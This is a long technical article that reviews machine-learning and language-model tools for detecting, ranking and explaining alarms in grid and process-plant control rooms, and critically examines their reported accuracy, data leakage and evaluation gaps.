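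The five facts don't include the time, the other alarms arriving in the same minute or the state of the network, so the model assesses each alarm in isolation. If a breaker's "open" alarm belonged to a fault on Monday and to maintenance on Thursday, all five values would be the same on both days, and so would the model's output. The model could score quite well just by memorising which assets had appeared in labelled incidents, as a lookup table could, but this would not help with an incident on equipment that had never failed before.

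A second step searched for the most similar past incident. The software converted each alarm into a list of numbers and calculated the Minkowski distance between the new alarm, x, and an old one, y:

distance = (|x₁ − y₁|ᵖ + |x₂ − y₂|ᵖ + … + |xₙ − yₙ|ᵖ)^(1/p)

With p = 1 this is the Manhattan distance, the sum of the differences, and with p = 2 it is the Euclidean distance. (Kelly swaps the two names.) The result depends heavily on how the software turns words into numbers. If it numbers the substations alphabetically, stations 12 and 13 count as close even if they are in different states. Two alarms at distance zero have the same recorded features but may come from different faults.

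### What 93 per cent accuracy means here

The team trained the network on 3,271 of the records and tested it on the remaining 82, of which 16 were event alarms. Kelly reports a test accuracy of about 93 per cent and warns that the sample was small. That accuracy is less impressive than it sounds, because a program that always answered "no event" would be right on 66 of the 82 test records, or 80 per cent. On the training records, the same program would score 92 per cent, compared with about 96 per cent for the network.

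An accuracy of 93 per cent on 82 records means about six errors. How much they matter depends on which kind they were:

| Errors on the 82 test records | Event alarms caught, of 16 | Recall | Precision |
|---|---|---|---|
| 6 false detections | 16 | 100% | 73% |
| 3 false detections, 3 misses | 13 | 81% | 81% |
| 6 misses | 10 | 62.5% | 100% |

Kelly does not say which it was, but a picture of the test software in his account allows a better estimate. The screen shows 82 alarms, 11 of them flagged as events, and an accuracy of 93.9 per cent, which means five errors. If these are the same 82 records, 16 of them are true event alarms. A model that caught c of those would have missed 16 − c and raised 11 − c false detections, making 27 − 2c errors in total. For that total to be five, c must be 11. The model would then have caught 11 event alarms, missed five and raised no false ones, for a recall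 of 69 per cent.

Kelly also describes a results window listing 12 detected alarms. If that window came from the same records with six errors, the classifier again caught 11 event alarms and missed five, this time with one false detection. Neither calculation is certain, because the pictures may show other test files, and 16 event alarms are too few to measure any model's recall precisely. Still, the classifier probably missed nearly a third of the alarms it was meant to find. That miss rate might be tolerable in a tool that adds a note beside an alarm, but it rules out hiding an alarm because the model labels it "no event". Kelly doesn't report recall by event, so the five missed alarms could have been all the alarms from one incident.

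### Alarms from one incident in both training and test sets

A test should measure how well a model performs on new incidents, which it can't do if some of an incident's alarms were in the training data. Suppose a line fault produces 20 alarms, and the developer assigns alarms to the training and test sets at random. The model might be trained on 19 of them and tested on the twentieth, which has the same substation and label. Chattering alarms make this worse because they sound repeatedly. The AEMO features exclude the time, so two soundings of the same alarm can be identical, with one in the training set and the other in the test set.

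Kelly describes the AEMO split only as percentages of records, 97.6 for training and 2.4 for testing, and mentions no rule for keeping an incident's alarms together, so the overlap could have occurred. However, the team does not appear to have drawn the test records at random. Event alarms made up 20 per cent of the test set but 8 per cent of the training set, and a random draw of 82 records would on average have contained about seven event alarms, not 16. The first 18 rows on the test screen are also numbered consecutively and cover less than a minute of 8 June, the day of the non-credible contingency.

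This looks like a test on one stretch of the alarm log. If the stretch contained whole incidents, the overlap would be small, but the 16 event alarms may then have come from only one or two incidents, and the result would be weak evidence about any others. If it cut through an incident, the model already had some of the information it was being tested on. This would also help the search for similar incidents, which could match an alarm to the earlier part of its own incident and report that as a very close precedent.

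Developers can easily prevent leakage between training and test data if they plan for it when they join the records. They give every incident an identifier and put all its alarms in either the training set or the test set. They then test on a later period than they trained on, and leave a gap between the two so that a long incident or a chattering sensor cannot span both. Repeated alarms that belong to no incident should be grouped and kept together in the same way. Any step that learns from the data, such as numbering the substations or scaling the values, should use only the training period.

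### What followed the 2024 prototype

The prototype ran on AEMO's own computers with real data, but not in real-time operations. Users loaded alarms from a file, so it had not reached even shadow mode, in which a tool runs on live data while operators work without seeing its output. The same project also produced a language-model prototype, which used synthetic alarms. Kelly promised that CSIRO would publish the source code, which would have let others check the split, but CSIRO's list of outputs from that stage has reports and a presentation and no code.

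In November 2024, members of the team presented the conference paper *Real-Time Machine Learning for Power Grid SCADA Alarm Event Detection Decision Support* in Chicago (Liu, Dalzell and colleagues, 2024). Much as before, they used a neural network together with a search for past events. According to their slides, the task was now to identify chattering alarms rather than alarms that belonged to an incident. They trained on about 4.7 million records from 1 to 24 May 2017 and tested on 6,752 records from the first hour of 25 May.

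The dataset is far larger and the split is chronological, and both are improvements. But the test hour begins one second after the training period ends, so a sensor that was chattering at midnight appears in both. Always predicting "chattering" would score 55 per cent. One hour of chattering alarms after midnight cannot support the slides' claim that critical alarm events are detected accurately, especially in peak periods. Engineers can find chattering alarms with a simple counter anyway.

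The data may not have come from AEMO's control room either. Kelly prints a sample of the project's synthetic alarms, which also begins on 1 May 2017. The synthetic set had 5.8 million records, close to the roughly 5.9 million that a month would hold at the rate in the slides. If the paper used this synthetic data, it did not extend the test on real incidents.

CSIRO then recorded no progress on the control-room topic in its 2024–25 round, and its *Stage 5 Interim report AR PST Topic 3* attributes the late start of the next stage to legal complexities in the research agreements. Work resumed in early 2025, led by a Monash University team and on a different subject. Goodwin, Vered and colleagues (2026), in *Topic 3 Stage 5 Control Room of the Future*, studied how AEMO's operators use their screens. They recommend using machine learning to group duplicate and cascading alarms as an early use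 of AI, and advise building on the 2024 work. Since they still present this as something to implement, the classifier had probably not gone into live use by May 2026.

Goodwin and colleagues fitted two operators with eye-tracking glasses during training exercises. In one exercise, an operator spent two and a half minutes investigating a line trip, using ten windows from four applications and switching between them 14 times. An alarm log would record almost none of this. Joining it to a log of which displays the operator opened, and when, would help to distinguish an alarm that the operator investigated and judged harmless from one that nobody looked at. Display logs would also be far easier to collect than eye-tracking data.

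## Learning alarm patterns from operators' responses

The AEMO classifier learned from incidents that operators had written up, so its labels were slow to produce. A program can instead learn from the command log without anyone labeling records. If operators nearly always start a standby pump after a certain alarm, the program can find that link, and a triage tool could then rank the alarm highly and suggest starting the pump. Most of the work described here comes from refineries, chemical plants and pipelines. The researchers mostly wanted to pass on experienced operators' knowledge or automate routine responses, so their results show more about which responses are common than about which alarms a tool could safely hide.

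### Counting what follows an alarm

The simplest method records which actions operators take within a set time after each alarm, say ten minutes. The confidence of the link between an alarm and an action is the share of those ten-minute windows that contain the action. Confidence alone favours common actions, because an operator who adjusts a pump every few minutes will adjust it after almost any alarm. Lift corrects for this by dividing the confidence by the share of all ten-minute windows, with or without the alarm, that contain the action. A lift of 1 means the action is as likely after the alarm as at any other time.

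Take two alarms in a hypothetical water control room:

| | Alarm A: low pipe pressure | Alarm B: low reservoir level |
|---|---|---|
| Action | Change a pump's speed | Start the standby pump |
| Times the alarm sounded | 200 | 20 |
| Times the action followed | 120 | 18 |
| Confidence | 60% | 90% |
| Share of all windows with the action | 50% | 2% |
| Lift | 60 ÷ 50 = 1.2 | 90 ÷ 2 = 45 |

Operators changed the pump's speed after 120 of the 200 A alarms, but they change it so often that chance alone would account for about 100 of those changes. The other 20 are probably not luck, but the link is weak. Operators started a pump after 18 of the 20 B alarms, where chance would give fewer than one start. With so few cases, the true confidence could plausibly be anywhere from 70 to 97 per cent, but the lift would still be at least 35.

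These figures depend heavily on the length of the window. If operators start the standby pump in 2 per cent of ten-minute windows, and the starts come at random, they start it in about 77 per cent of twelve-hour windows. With a twelve-hour window, lift could not exceed about 1.3 even if a start followed every alarm.

Researchers have used very different time windows to link alarms with operator actions. *Towards Operator 4.0, Increasing Production Efficiency and Reducing Operator Workload* (Dörgő, Varga and colleagues, 2018) used 60 seconds at a Hungarian refinery. *Identifying procedural automation opportunities in the process industry using pattern mining* (van der Hoorn, 2023) used more than three years of records from two units at Shell's Rotterdam site, and kept the window open until the alarm cleared and for up to 12 hours afterwards. The long window captured an operator returning a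 fan to automatic control about eight hours after a vibration alarm, but such a long window also includes a great deal of unrelated work.

To sort the relevant actions from the rest, van der Hoorn used a chi-squared test, which compares the observed counts with those expected if the actions had nothing to do with the alarm. Suppose operators adjust a fan 500 times in a year, and the windows after a vibration alarm cover 2 per cent of that year. About 10 adjustments should fall inside the windows and 490 outside. If 60 fall inside, then

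χ² = (60 − 10)² / 10 + (440 − 490)² / 490 ≈ 255,

far above the 3.8 that statisticians usually require for a test of this kind. The score exaggerates the evidence, though. An operator may lower a fan's speed in four quick steps, and the test treats these as four independent actions. Van der Hoorn used the scores only for ranking, and kept the 30 instruments and controllers with the strongest links to each alarm.

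### What a strong link leaves open

Even a lift of 45 does not prove that operators started the pump because of the alarm. Suppose they start it at about 06:15 every working day, when demand rises, and the same rise sets off the low-level alarm. Lift would be high even if nobody looked at the alarm. Developers could detect this by checking whether operators also start the pump at about 06:15 on working days when the alarm does not go off.

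In other cases, operators cause the alarm. Van der Hoorn ranked the Shell alarms by how suitable the operators' responses were for automation. Among the top ten, the alarm with the most predictable response was a high-level alarm on a vessel of transport oil. Staff explained that operators filled the vessel past its limit on purpose because an automated procedure needed the extra oil.

An action can also clear an alarm without solving the problem. In *Process Discovery of Operator Actions in Response to Alarms in Industrial Facilities*, Li (2018) gives an example from a pipeline's log. Flow falls through three successive low limits in 45 seconds. Four minutes later the operator enters a "Limit Change" command, and all three alarms clear within the same second. The timing suggests that the operator moved the alarm limits and the flow didn't change. This may have been appropriate, for instance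 if the pipeline had switched to a lower flow rate, but the log doesn't give the reason. Li treats the command as one that clears the alarm, and hoped that new operators would learn from the links he found between alarms and actions. A tool built on those links could teach people to clear alarms by moving the limits.

One way round this is to check whether the trouble came back. Tamascelli, Scarponi and colleagues (2021), in *A Data-driven Approach to Improve Control Room Operators' Response*, took 26,473 alarm records from an ammonia plant and looked for cases in which an operator acknowledged an alarm and the same instrument raised another within 30 minutes. They found 119. They then trained a model on two thirds of the records to predict such cases, and tested it on the rest, which contained 41. The model gave each record a probability, and the results depended on how high that had to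 be before the software flagged the record:

| Threshold | Records flagged | Recurrences caught, of 41 | Recall | Precision |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 (the default) | 4 | 2 | 5% | 50% |
| 0.012 | 110 | about 37 | 90% | 34% |

Tamascelli and colleagues rightly dismiss the 99.5 per cent accuracy at the default threshold because recurrences are so rare. The lower threshold of 0.012 looks far more useful, but they chose it after seeing the results on the test records. A fair test would apply it to new data, where recall could well be lower. Most of the alarms also came from one month in 2017, when a power failure forced an emergency shutdown, so the model may have learned the features of that one upset.

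The study measures what happened after operators acknowledged an alarm. Acknowledging an alarm is not a control action, so the study cannot show whether any particular action worked. If the alarm recurred, the operator might have chosen the wrong remedy or done nothing, or a chattering sensor might have needed a wider deadband.

Judging whether an action was right requires estimating what would have happened without it. The log contains little evidence for this estimate, because operators left the standby pump off after only two of the 20 B alarms, and they probably had a reason both times. Tan, Schmidt and colleagues, most of them at the control-system maker ABB, instead trained a neural network to predict ten minutes ahead how changing a pump's speed on Draugen, a Norwegian oil platform, would affect signals that can trip equipment. An operator could then use the model to test an action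 from the historical record before taking it. They chose a learned model because conventional simulators of such plants run only five to ten times faster than the plant, so an operator would wait 6 to 12 minutes to simulate a process that takes an hour to settle. They describe the trial as successful but give no error figures. A network trained on past operation is also likely to be least reliable for actions that operators have rarely tried.

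### Mining sequences of actions

Many responses take several steps. When a fan at the Shell site vibrates too much, the operator acknowledges the alarm, switches the fan to manual control, reduces its speed, waits for the alarm to clear and later returns the fan to automatic. Sequence mining looks for such chains. The program collects the events in each alarm's window and finds single events that occur in enough of the windows. It extends these to pairs, then to triples, and so on until no chain of the next length is common enough. Other events may come between the steps of a chain. A chain's support is the share of windows that contain it.

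Short chains always have at least as much support as the longer chains that contain them, so ranking by support puts "acknowledge the alarm" at the top. Van der Hoorn therefore stopped counting a short chain wherever a longer common chain contained it. For the fan alarm, 32 windows contained the steps up to the alarm clearing, and 17 of these also contained the return to automatic control. The shorter chain was then counted in only 15 windows, and the full response ranked first with 17.

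Van der Hoorn then tested the method on ten alarms whose correct responses he had established from plant documents and conversations with operators. For eight of them, the top-ranked chain was the correct response. For another, it was the correct response with one extra action. For the tenth, the most common chain was muting the alarm. This is better evidence than a count of links because the chains were checked against known correct responses. But the test covered only ten alarms, including a fan-vibration alarm much like the one used to design the method.

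Support was also low, with the correct chain appearing in only 10 to 30 per cent of the windows for each test alarm, even after van der Hoorn had removed cases in which the alarm cleared without a control action. Some of this variety is legitimate. Operators also commonly responded to the fan alarm by increasing the speed, and staff confirmed that this works too, because the fan vibrates most at one particular speed and the operator can move it away in either direction. On a compressor alarm, operators habitually used a different control from the three in Shell's documents, and it is impossible to tell from the log which method was better.

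Li's pipeline study used a simpler measure of order, from a technique called the heuristics miner. It compares how often event B comes directly after event A with how often A comes directly after B:

dependency = (A then B − B then A) / (A then B + B then A + 1)

If B directly followed A nine times and the reverse never happened, the dependency is 9/10, or 0.9, which Li treated as a strong link. But the result is the same whether A occurred ten times or 5,000 times, because the measure ignores how often A occurred without B, which confidence is meant to show.

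The log held 13,917 events from one year. When Li linked only events from the same piece of equipment, he obtained four or five useful sets of relationships. Linking events across equipment gave richer chains, such as a valve closing, which led to a pump closing and then an alarm. But this method also connected one pair of commands to most of the other events in the log, possibly because the system recorded several different actions under the same name. Li left checking the chains with people who knew the pipeline for later work.

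Operators may carry out the same steps in a different order, so Dörgő and colleagues ignored order at first and looked for sets of actions that occurred together. Their four months of records contained nearly 10,000 short bursts of operator actions. One controller appeared in 17 per cent of the bursts, and a second appeared with it in 9 per cent, or a little over half of the first controller's bursts. When they examined this pair more closely, they found nine links between operator actions and only two between an action and an alarm. One pair is a small sample, but it suggests that operators' commands often follow from their own earlier commands, and an algorithm that looks for alarm-action patterns may wrongly link these commands to whatever alarm happened to sound.

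All of these methods need repeated events to learn from. Li excluded events that occurred ten times or fewer, and van der Hoorn ranked only the 400 most frequent alarms. A critical alarm that has sounded twice in three years would not appear in the results, so a site cannot treat the lack of a learned response as evidence that the alarm is unimportant.

### Matching a new flood with past floods

In *An intelligent transformation* (August 2026), Kondaveeti, an engineer at the oil company CNOOC, argues that particular disturbances produce repeatable alarm floods and that plants can turn the usual responses into rules. He reports fewer nuisance alarms and faster responses but gives no figures. If floods do repeat, a program can find the most similar past flood and show the operator what operators did then.

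The two lists will rarely be identical, so the program first has to line them up. Van der Hoorn describes a technique for this that biologists use to compare DNA. It awards points for alarms that match and deducts points for mismatches and gaps. Suppose that a match earns 2 points and that a mismatch or a gap costs 1. A past line fault produced five alarms, and the new flood has four:

| Past flood | Relay trip | Breaker 1 open | Breaker 2 open | Low voltage | Overload |
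|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| New flood | Relay trip | Breaker 1 open | (gap) | Low voltage | Overload |
| Points | +2 | +2 | −1 | +2 | +2 |

The total is 7. To find the best arrangement without trying them all, the program fills in a grid, with one flood along the top and the other down the side. Each cell holds the best score for the two lists up to that point:

score(i, j) = the largest of
- score(i − 1, j − 1) + 2 if the alarms match, or − 1 if they don't
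- score(i − 1, j) − 1
- score(i, j − 1) − 1

This is the Needleman-Wunsch method, which compares two lists from end to end. The Smith-Waterman method also lets a cell's score reset to zero, so it finds the best-matching stretch within longer lists. This makes it suitable for an alarm flood in which two disturbances overlap.

Both methods are sensitive to small changes in order. Van der Hoorn, who was comparing operators' responses, shows that swapping two neighbouring events can lower the score as much as replacing one event with an entirely different one. He switched to a measure that counts a swap as a single edit. Alarm floods on a grid have the same problem, because the breakers at the two ends of a line open almost together and their alarms may reach the control room in either order. Developers could treat alarms that arrive within a few seconds of each other as simultaneous.

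A very high score can be more dangerous than a low one. If a new flood repeats all 30 alarms from a past flood and adds an overload on the parallel line, it scores 59 out of a possible 60. If the tool then reports a near-perfect match and shows the previous response, the operator may overlook the new overload alarm. The alignment already marks that alarm as a gap, so the tool should show it above the match.

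### Working out which alarm came first

An operator who knows which alarm started a flood of alarms can often ignore many of the others. Arrival times don't reliably identify that alarm. For example, when a leak lowers the pressure in a pipe and the low pressure trips a pump, the pump's alarm may arrive first if the pressure alarm has a 30-second on-delay.

Tan and colleagues start from the plant's layout, which shows which equipment could affect which, and then check the suspected causes against the measurements with a quantity called transfer entropy. It measures how much the recent past of one signal, X, helps to predict another, Y, beyond what Y's own past already reveals:

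T(X→Y) = Σ p(y′, y, x) × log₂ [ p(y′ | y, x) / p(y′ | y) ]

Here x and y are the current values of the two signals, y′ is the next value of Y, and the sum runs over all combinations of values. Suppose a valve opens or closes at random each minute, and the flow follows it one minute later. The flow's own past doesn't help predict its next value, but the valve's position determines it, so the transfer entropy is one bit from valve to flow and zero from flow to valve.

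However, one measurement can help predict another without affecting it. If a storm lowers the voltage at substation B and, a minute later, at substation C, B's voltage will help predict C's even if neither affects the other. Checking only the causes that the plant layout allows removes some of these false links, but not those between connected places. Dörgő and colleagues also point out that each operator intervention changes the process and therefore the alarms that follow, so a cause that operators usually catch in time may leave few visible effects in the data. Transfer entropy also needs many examples to estimate the probabilities, and there are few examples of serious faults.

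Even a correct answer would not justify hiding the later alarms, because the urgent one may be among them, as the overload was in the line fault.

### Alarms expected in a given plant state

Another approach is to learn which alarms are normal for the plant's current state, without using operators' responses. When a nuclear reactor trips (shuts down suddenly), an older control room may show 20 to 30 alarms, but an upgraded digital one can list 150 to 200 on a single screen. Most of them are expected during a shutdown. In *Develop and Document a State-Based Alarm System for a Nuclear Power Plant*, written for Idaho National Laboratory, Langstrand, McDonald and Nguyen (2020) trained a neural network to recognise these expected alarms so that a display could suppress them and leave the unexpected ones.

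The data came from 20 runs of a full-plant simulator. The network takes about ten seconds of readings from 655 plant signals and estimates, on a scale from 0 (off) to 1 (on), whether each of 751 alarms should be on. The software subtracts this estimate from the alarm's actual state and calls the alarm unexpected if the difference exceeds 0.8, so an active alarm is unexpected only if its estimate is below 0.2. This threshold errs towards hiding too much on a display that hides expected alarms, because even an active alarm with an estimate of only 0.3 would be hidden.

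| Simulator test | Alarms | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Normal shutdown and cooling | about 40 | Wrongly called six expected alarms unexpected |
| Steam pipe break during the same shutdown | 48 new | Called 46 unexpected and at least one expected |
| Small coolant leak that leads to a reactor trip | 105 | Called 36 unexpected, including 7 of the first 50 |

The leak gave the most encouraging result. According to Langstrand and colleagues, the seven unexpected alarms among the first 50 showed why the reactor had tripped. Earlier test runs had gone worse, and in one the network recognised only 42 of 80 expected alarms.

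The steam break matters more for deciding whether to hide alarms. The network classified at least one of the new alarms as normal because the same alarm had been expected earlier in the shutdown. A display that suppressed expected alarms would have hidden it during a serious accident. This is hard to reconcile with the researchers' statement that the models highlighted the faults without unintentionally filtering any out.

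Two former licensed operators of the plant the simulator reproduces reviewed the work, but avoided a direct answer when asked whether the network had suppressed the right alarms. They pointed out that an unexpected alarm may not be important. For example, the valves that isolate the steam lines close after a steam break, which is abnormal, but their alarm doesn't help find the cause. For the slow leak, one comment was that the operator would already be watching pressure and water level fall, and would trip the reactor by hand before the alarms were much use. Among other things, the reviewers suggested showing the network's output on a separate screen and leaving the normal alarm list as it was.

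It is also unclear whether the network was worth training. The pandemic and problems with access to the simulator prevented a planned comparison with a system set up by a human expert. Listing the alarms recorded during one fault-free trip might have identified much the same 36. The network may not have saved much labour, because staff still had to design and run scenarios for it, and each took about four hours to set up the first time. Its main advantage over the action-mining methods is that it would not copy operators' habits, including any habit of neglecting an alarm.

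### Chevron and Honeywell

At a 2025 conference for users of Honeywell's control systems, Amit Jain, a senior process control engineer at Chevron, described a project that combines several of these ideas and draws on five to ten years of alarms, operator actions and outcomes. Control Global's *Chevron digitalizes operator knowledge* reports that the team began with machine learning alone and got "a lot of hallucinations". Jain explained that several things are always happening at once in a large plant, so an action that follows an alarm may be a response to something elsewhere. The model could not distinguish these actions from responses to the alarm, and lift has the same limitation.

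Chevron and Honeywell then built a knowledge graph, a map of how the equipment, the control system and the safety procedures relate to one another. It includes the physical connections between equipment and which alarms could lead to which shutdowns. Suppose alarms sound on a compressor and a tank, and two minutes later the operator closes a valve. Closing the valve could be a response to either alarm, judging by timing alone. If the graph shows that the valve feeds the tank and has no connection to the compressor, the program can rule out the compressor alarm. But the graph does not show which of two alarms on the same tank the operator was responding to, or whether closing the valve was a good idea. Chevron leaves that last judgement to people, who must approve each recommended response before it appears on the operators' console.

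Control Global gives no error rates from before or after the graph was added, so it is hard to say how much the graph improved the results. Van der Hoorn's work suggests that the benefit may vary. He used piping diagrams in a similar way, to narrow the search for the fan alarm from 13,139 instruments and controllers to 383. The chi-squared test picked out the same ones with or without the diagrams, so their main benefit was to cut the computing time from 86 seconds to 6. A map probably adds little when an alarm has a distinctive response that operators have repeated many times, and more when several disturbances overlap. Operators most need help in these overlapping cases, which are the ones Jain described.

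Honeywell has since released the Experion Operations Assistant, which aims to warn operators before an alarm sounds. According to Automation World's *Honeywell Releases AI Industrial Operations Technology* (2026), when Chevron and TotalEnergies tried it out, its predictions came on average 5 to 10 minutes before the alarm incidents would normally have occurred. In the reservoir example, a five-minute warning would give the operator 25 minutes to start the pump instead of 20.

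But average lead time doesn't measure how often the tool is right. If a plant had 100 alarm incidents and the tool predicted only 30 of them, each eight minutes ahead, the average would still be eight minutes despite the 70 misses. The tool might also have raised hundreds of false warnings. Automation World doesn't report how many incidents the tool missed or how many of its warnings were false.

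The lead time also needs a comparison with simpler methods. The reservoir's level was falling by 2 centimetres a minute, so it stood at 1.60 metres five minutes before it reached the 1.50-metre alarm. A program that extended the trend in a straight line would have predicted the alarm then. Raising the alarm limit to 1.60 metres would have gained the same five minutes, but would have caused more alarms on ordinary days. A learned model is worth using only if it does better than both, for example by detecting faults that show up in several measurements before any one of them approaches its limit.

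A live pilot cannot easily show whether the tool's predictions are accurate, because operators act on them. If the tool predicts an alarm, the operator adjusts the plant, and the alarm never sounds, the tool may have prevented an incident or its prediction may have been wrong. In shadow mode, operators would not see the predictions, so each one could be checked against what happened without their reactions to it affecting the result.

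## Adding a language model to explain and rank alarms

The programs described so far return a link, a score or a similar past flood, and operators still have to work out what it means for the current event. A language model can explain these results in words. It can also use text that pattern mining ignores, such as operating procedures and old log entries. But a wrong explanation reads as smoothly as a right one, so a lot depends on the ordinary software that chooses the model's input and checks its output.

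### From an alarm list to an explanation with sources

For the line fault, with its 40 alarms and the urgent overload on the parallel line, a typical tool would work through six steps:

| Step | In the line fault | A possible mistake |
|---|---|---|
| Select alarms and measurements | Take the last five minutes of data from the line and everything connected to it | The selection omits the parallel line |
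| Retrieve documents | Find the overload procedure and the log of a similar trip last winter | The search returns a procedure that engineers have since replaced |
| Build a summary | Calculate that the parallel line carries 112% of its rating | The program applies the winter rating in July |
| Query the model | Ask for the likely cause, the most urgent alarm and the reasons | The model names the wrong cause |
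| Check the answer | Confirm that every alarm and number in it appears in the summary | The facts are real but the conclusion is wrong |
| Show the sources | Link each statement to an alarm record or a paragraph of the procedure | The paragraph doesn't support the statement |

Retrieval usually relies on embeddings, lists of numbers that place passages with similar meanings close together. The program converts the current alarms into an embedding and fetches the nearest passages, much as the AEMO prototype looked for the nearest past incident. The procedures for line 4 and line 5 may differ by only a few words, so the program should filter by equipment and date of issue before it compares embeddings.

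Only the fourth step needs a language model. Ordinary code can calculate the overload more reliably than a model can. Developers can make the model choose from a fixed list of causes that includes "unknown". Lybeck, Yadav and colleagues at Idaho National Laboratory warn that a language model can respond differently to the same prompt. Two operators who ask about the same fault could then receive different explanations. Developers can reduce this variation by making the model always pick its most probable next word.

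The automatic check catches invented details more easily than misjudgements. If the answer mentions breaker 7 and the summary doesn't, the program can reject the answer. But an answer that wrongly describes the overload as an expected result of the trip would pass, because the overload and the trip both appear in the summary. Links to sources help only if the operator has time to open them.

### Searching history, diagnosing a live event and proposing an action

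An operator might ask when an alarm last occurred, what is causing it now, or what to do about it. The first answer is in the archive, and anyone can check it by repeating the search. The cause of a live event may not be recorded yet, and engineers sometimes establish it only days later. Advice on what to do also depends on predicting how the grid or plant will respond.

Kelly made a similar distinction in the AEMO project. He thought language models could help interpret data and prepare the paperwork for actions, such as drafting a switching plan for an operator to approve. He considered them, as they were in 2024, poorly suited to deciding what to do, because that stage relies on simulation, forecasting and risk assessment. Models have improved a great deal since then, but their answers, however fluent, still do not replace power-flow calculations.

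A chat window makes it easy to miss the differences between retrieved records, suspected causes and suggested actions. In Kelly's examples, an operator types or says "find last occurrence of this alarm" and then asks how to resolve the problem at the station, with sources. Both answers would appear in the same window and style, though the second is much harder to verify. A tool should label the three kinds of output differently.

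### EPRI's alarm-query prototype

EPRI's tool began as a way to search alarm records. AEMO barred language models from its real data, so Kelly's team built the prototype on synthetic alarms. The software turned the alarm records into a knowledge graph and converted typed questions into searches of it. In Kelly's examples, the user asks for a list of devices, a list of substations and details of one device. An ordinary filter could answer all three questions, so the examples show that the interface works but give little evidence of its value during a fault.

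EPRI named the tool aLLarMa, and EPRI's *Real Time Operations* mentions plans to apply it to real data in 2025. In a public webinar in March, EPRI (2026) showed an online demonstration that finds voltage alarms and chattering alarms and sorts alarms by hour. Each answer combines a diagram, a table and a written explanation, which is longer for novices than for experts. The tool started with searching, and the latest version also suggests basic actions.

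EPRI keeps the operational data separate from the language model and claims that its guardrails "eliminate hallucinations". The separation makes invented alarm records less likely, because the rows come from a database, but it does not ensure that the search matches the question. Kelly notes that alarm descriptions are often truncated and inconsistent. If one substation reports "BREAKER OPEN" and another "CB TRIP", a search for the first phrase misses the second substation's alarms, and the operator sees an accurate but incomplete table. If the search returns nothing, the model may write that no breakers opened.

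Operators are more likely to notice such an error if they can see the search. *GridCoPilot for Thermal Events* (2026), a report from Pacific Northwest National Laboratory, describes a tool that converts questions about heatwaves and cold spells into database queries that people can audit. An alarm tool could show its query in the same way, along with the number of records it searched.

EPRI's slides contain no test results. *aLLarMa*, by Shah, Kelly and Tang, presents a separate benchmark of retrieval and modification tasks, run on a workstation and a small 240-watt appliance. It links its figures to the raw test logs, so outsiders can check the scores. But a question-and-answer benchmark can't show whether operators find events sooner, because during an alarm flood they may not know which question to ask.

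### SEA-IT

The National Laboratory of the Rockies, a US Department of Energy laboratory, has a more ambitious design called the SCADA Enhanced Alarm Intelligence Tool (SEA-IT), which Kroposki presents in *Generative AI for Grid Operations*. SEA-IT is part of eGridGPT, a project that combines language models with a digital twin (a simulation that follows the real grid). An operator asks the tool to check the alarms and run simulations. The tool uses an alarm database, the operating instructions and other software to produce proposals, which the operator accepts or rejects.

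In Kroposki's example, the tool reports that no measurements are arriving from many substations and offers to restart the data link. It reports overloaded lines and offers to rerun the power-flow calculation, which estimates how much power each line carries. It then reports falling frequency and offers to change generator output. The operator answers each offer with Y or N.

Those three keystrokes have very different consequences. Rerunning a calculation doesn't change the grid, while changing generator output could relieve one line and overload another. The proposals also depend on each other. While measurements are missing, the reported overloads and the new calculation may be based on old readings, so the operator should resolve the data link question first. The operator can't see that dependence in a row of yes-or-no prompts unless the tool displays it.

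By June, a SEA-IT dashboard was running a model on the laboratory's own premises, as Choi (2026) showed in *Control Room of the Future*. Choi, the project's engineering lead, also gives three reasons for caution: the grid obeys physical laws, not probabilities; a model's training may not cover extreme events; and confidentiality agreements keep grid data from developers. Neither presentation reports how often the tool identifies an event correctly or how long it takes.

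Both laboratories' tools can run without the internet. According to Kroposki, American grid security rules currently allow no cloud service, so a utility may have to use a model small enough for its own hardware. Results from a larger cloud model may not hold for the smaller one.

### Ranking the causes of an alarm flood

*Every Alarm Has a Cause* (2026) tested ranking on computer-generated telecommunications alarm storms, for which the true cause is known exactly. A language model ranked the possible causes less accurately than a method that simply used the severity recorded with each alarm. The model's first three choices included the true cause in 62.5 per cent of incidents, barely more often than its first choice alone was correct. A method based on the timing of the alarms had a correct first choice less often than the model, in 45 per cent of incidents, but its first three choices included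 the true cause in 72.5 per cent.

When a site lost power, the language model never identified the cause, because a site without power sends no alarm and so was missing from the list. Simple rules based on the alarms failed for the same reason. Two methods that followed the network map scored 100 and 83 per cent on 12 such incidents, because they could flag a site as the possible cause when all the equipment it hosted went quiet at once.

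A grid operator could face the same problem when a substation loses both its supply and its communications. The ranking program should therefore draw its candidates from the network map as well as from the alarm list. The percentages come from artificial telecom faults and don't transfer to a grid, but a utility should make the same comparison by checking whether the language model ranks alarms better than sorting them by recorded priority.

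### Alhazmi's 39 simulated episodes

The most detailed results come from a model that managed a simulated plant by itself. *Large reasoning models for abnormal situation management in safety-critical industrial processes* (Alhazmi, 2026) tested whether a general-purpose language model could handle upsets that defeat basic control. Alhazmi, who works at the chemical company SABIC, used the Tennessee Eastman process, a simulated chemical plant that researchers have long used to compare control methods.

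The experiment had 13 scenarios, each run three times with different measurement noise, for 39 episodes of up to 48 simulated hours. Basic control alone was enough in five scenarios. In five others, all safety-critical, reactor pressure rose under basic control until the plant shut down. The last three required a change in product composition that basic control could not achieve.

The software called the model when a new alarm sounded and every two hours, up to 12 times per episode. Each time, it sent the model a summary of active alarms, trends, margins to each limit and the time left before the plant reached them. The model had to choose one of 12 diagnoses and one action, such as changing a setpoint, turning on a protective control or doing nothing. It could first test an action in a simulation, though the simulation did not include the actual disturbance. A separate program checked the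 action before applying it.

| Configuration | Episodes kept within limits, of 39 | Correct cause named at least once | Model cost per episode |
|---|---|---|---|
| Basic control | 24 | – | – |
| Engineered controller | 39 | – | – |
| Claude Sonnet 5, high reasoning effort | 39 | 85% | $2.32 |
| Claude Sonnet 5, low reasoning effort | 38 | 82% | $1.31 |
| GLM-5.2 | 37 | 77% | $0.67 |
| DeepSeek-V4-Flash | 39 | 74% | $0.07 |

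Sonnet 5 at high effort, without any special training, kept the plant within limits in all 39 episodes, including the 15 safety-critical ones that basic control lost. The task was easier than this suggests, because Alhazmi had created the basic version by switching off two protective parts of a published control scheme, and the model could switch them back on. A fixed table of rules with the same options kept the plant equally safe. Alhazmi acknowledges this but argues that the model contributes by diagnosing faults, because it named the correct cause in all 15 safety-critical episodes, while the rule table did so in 2.

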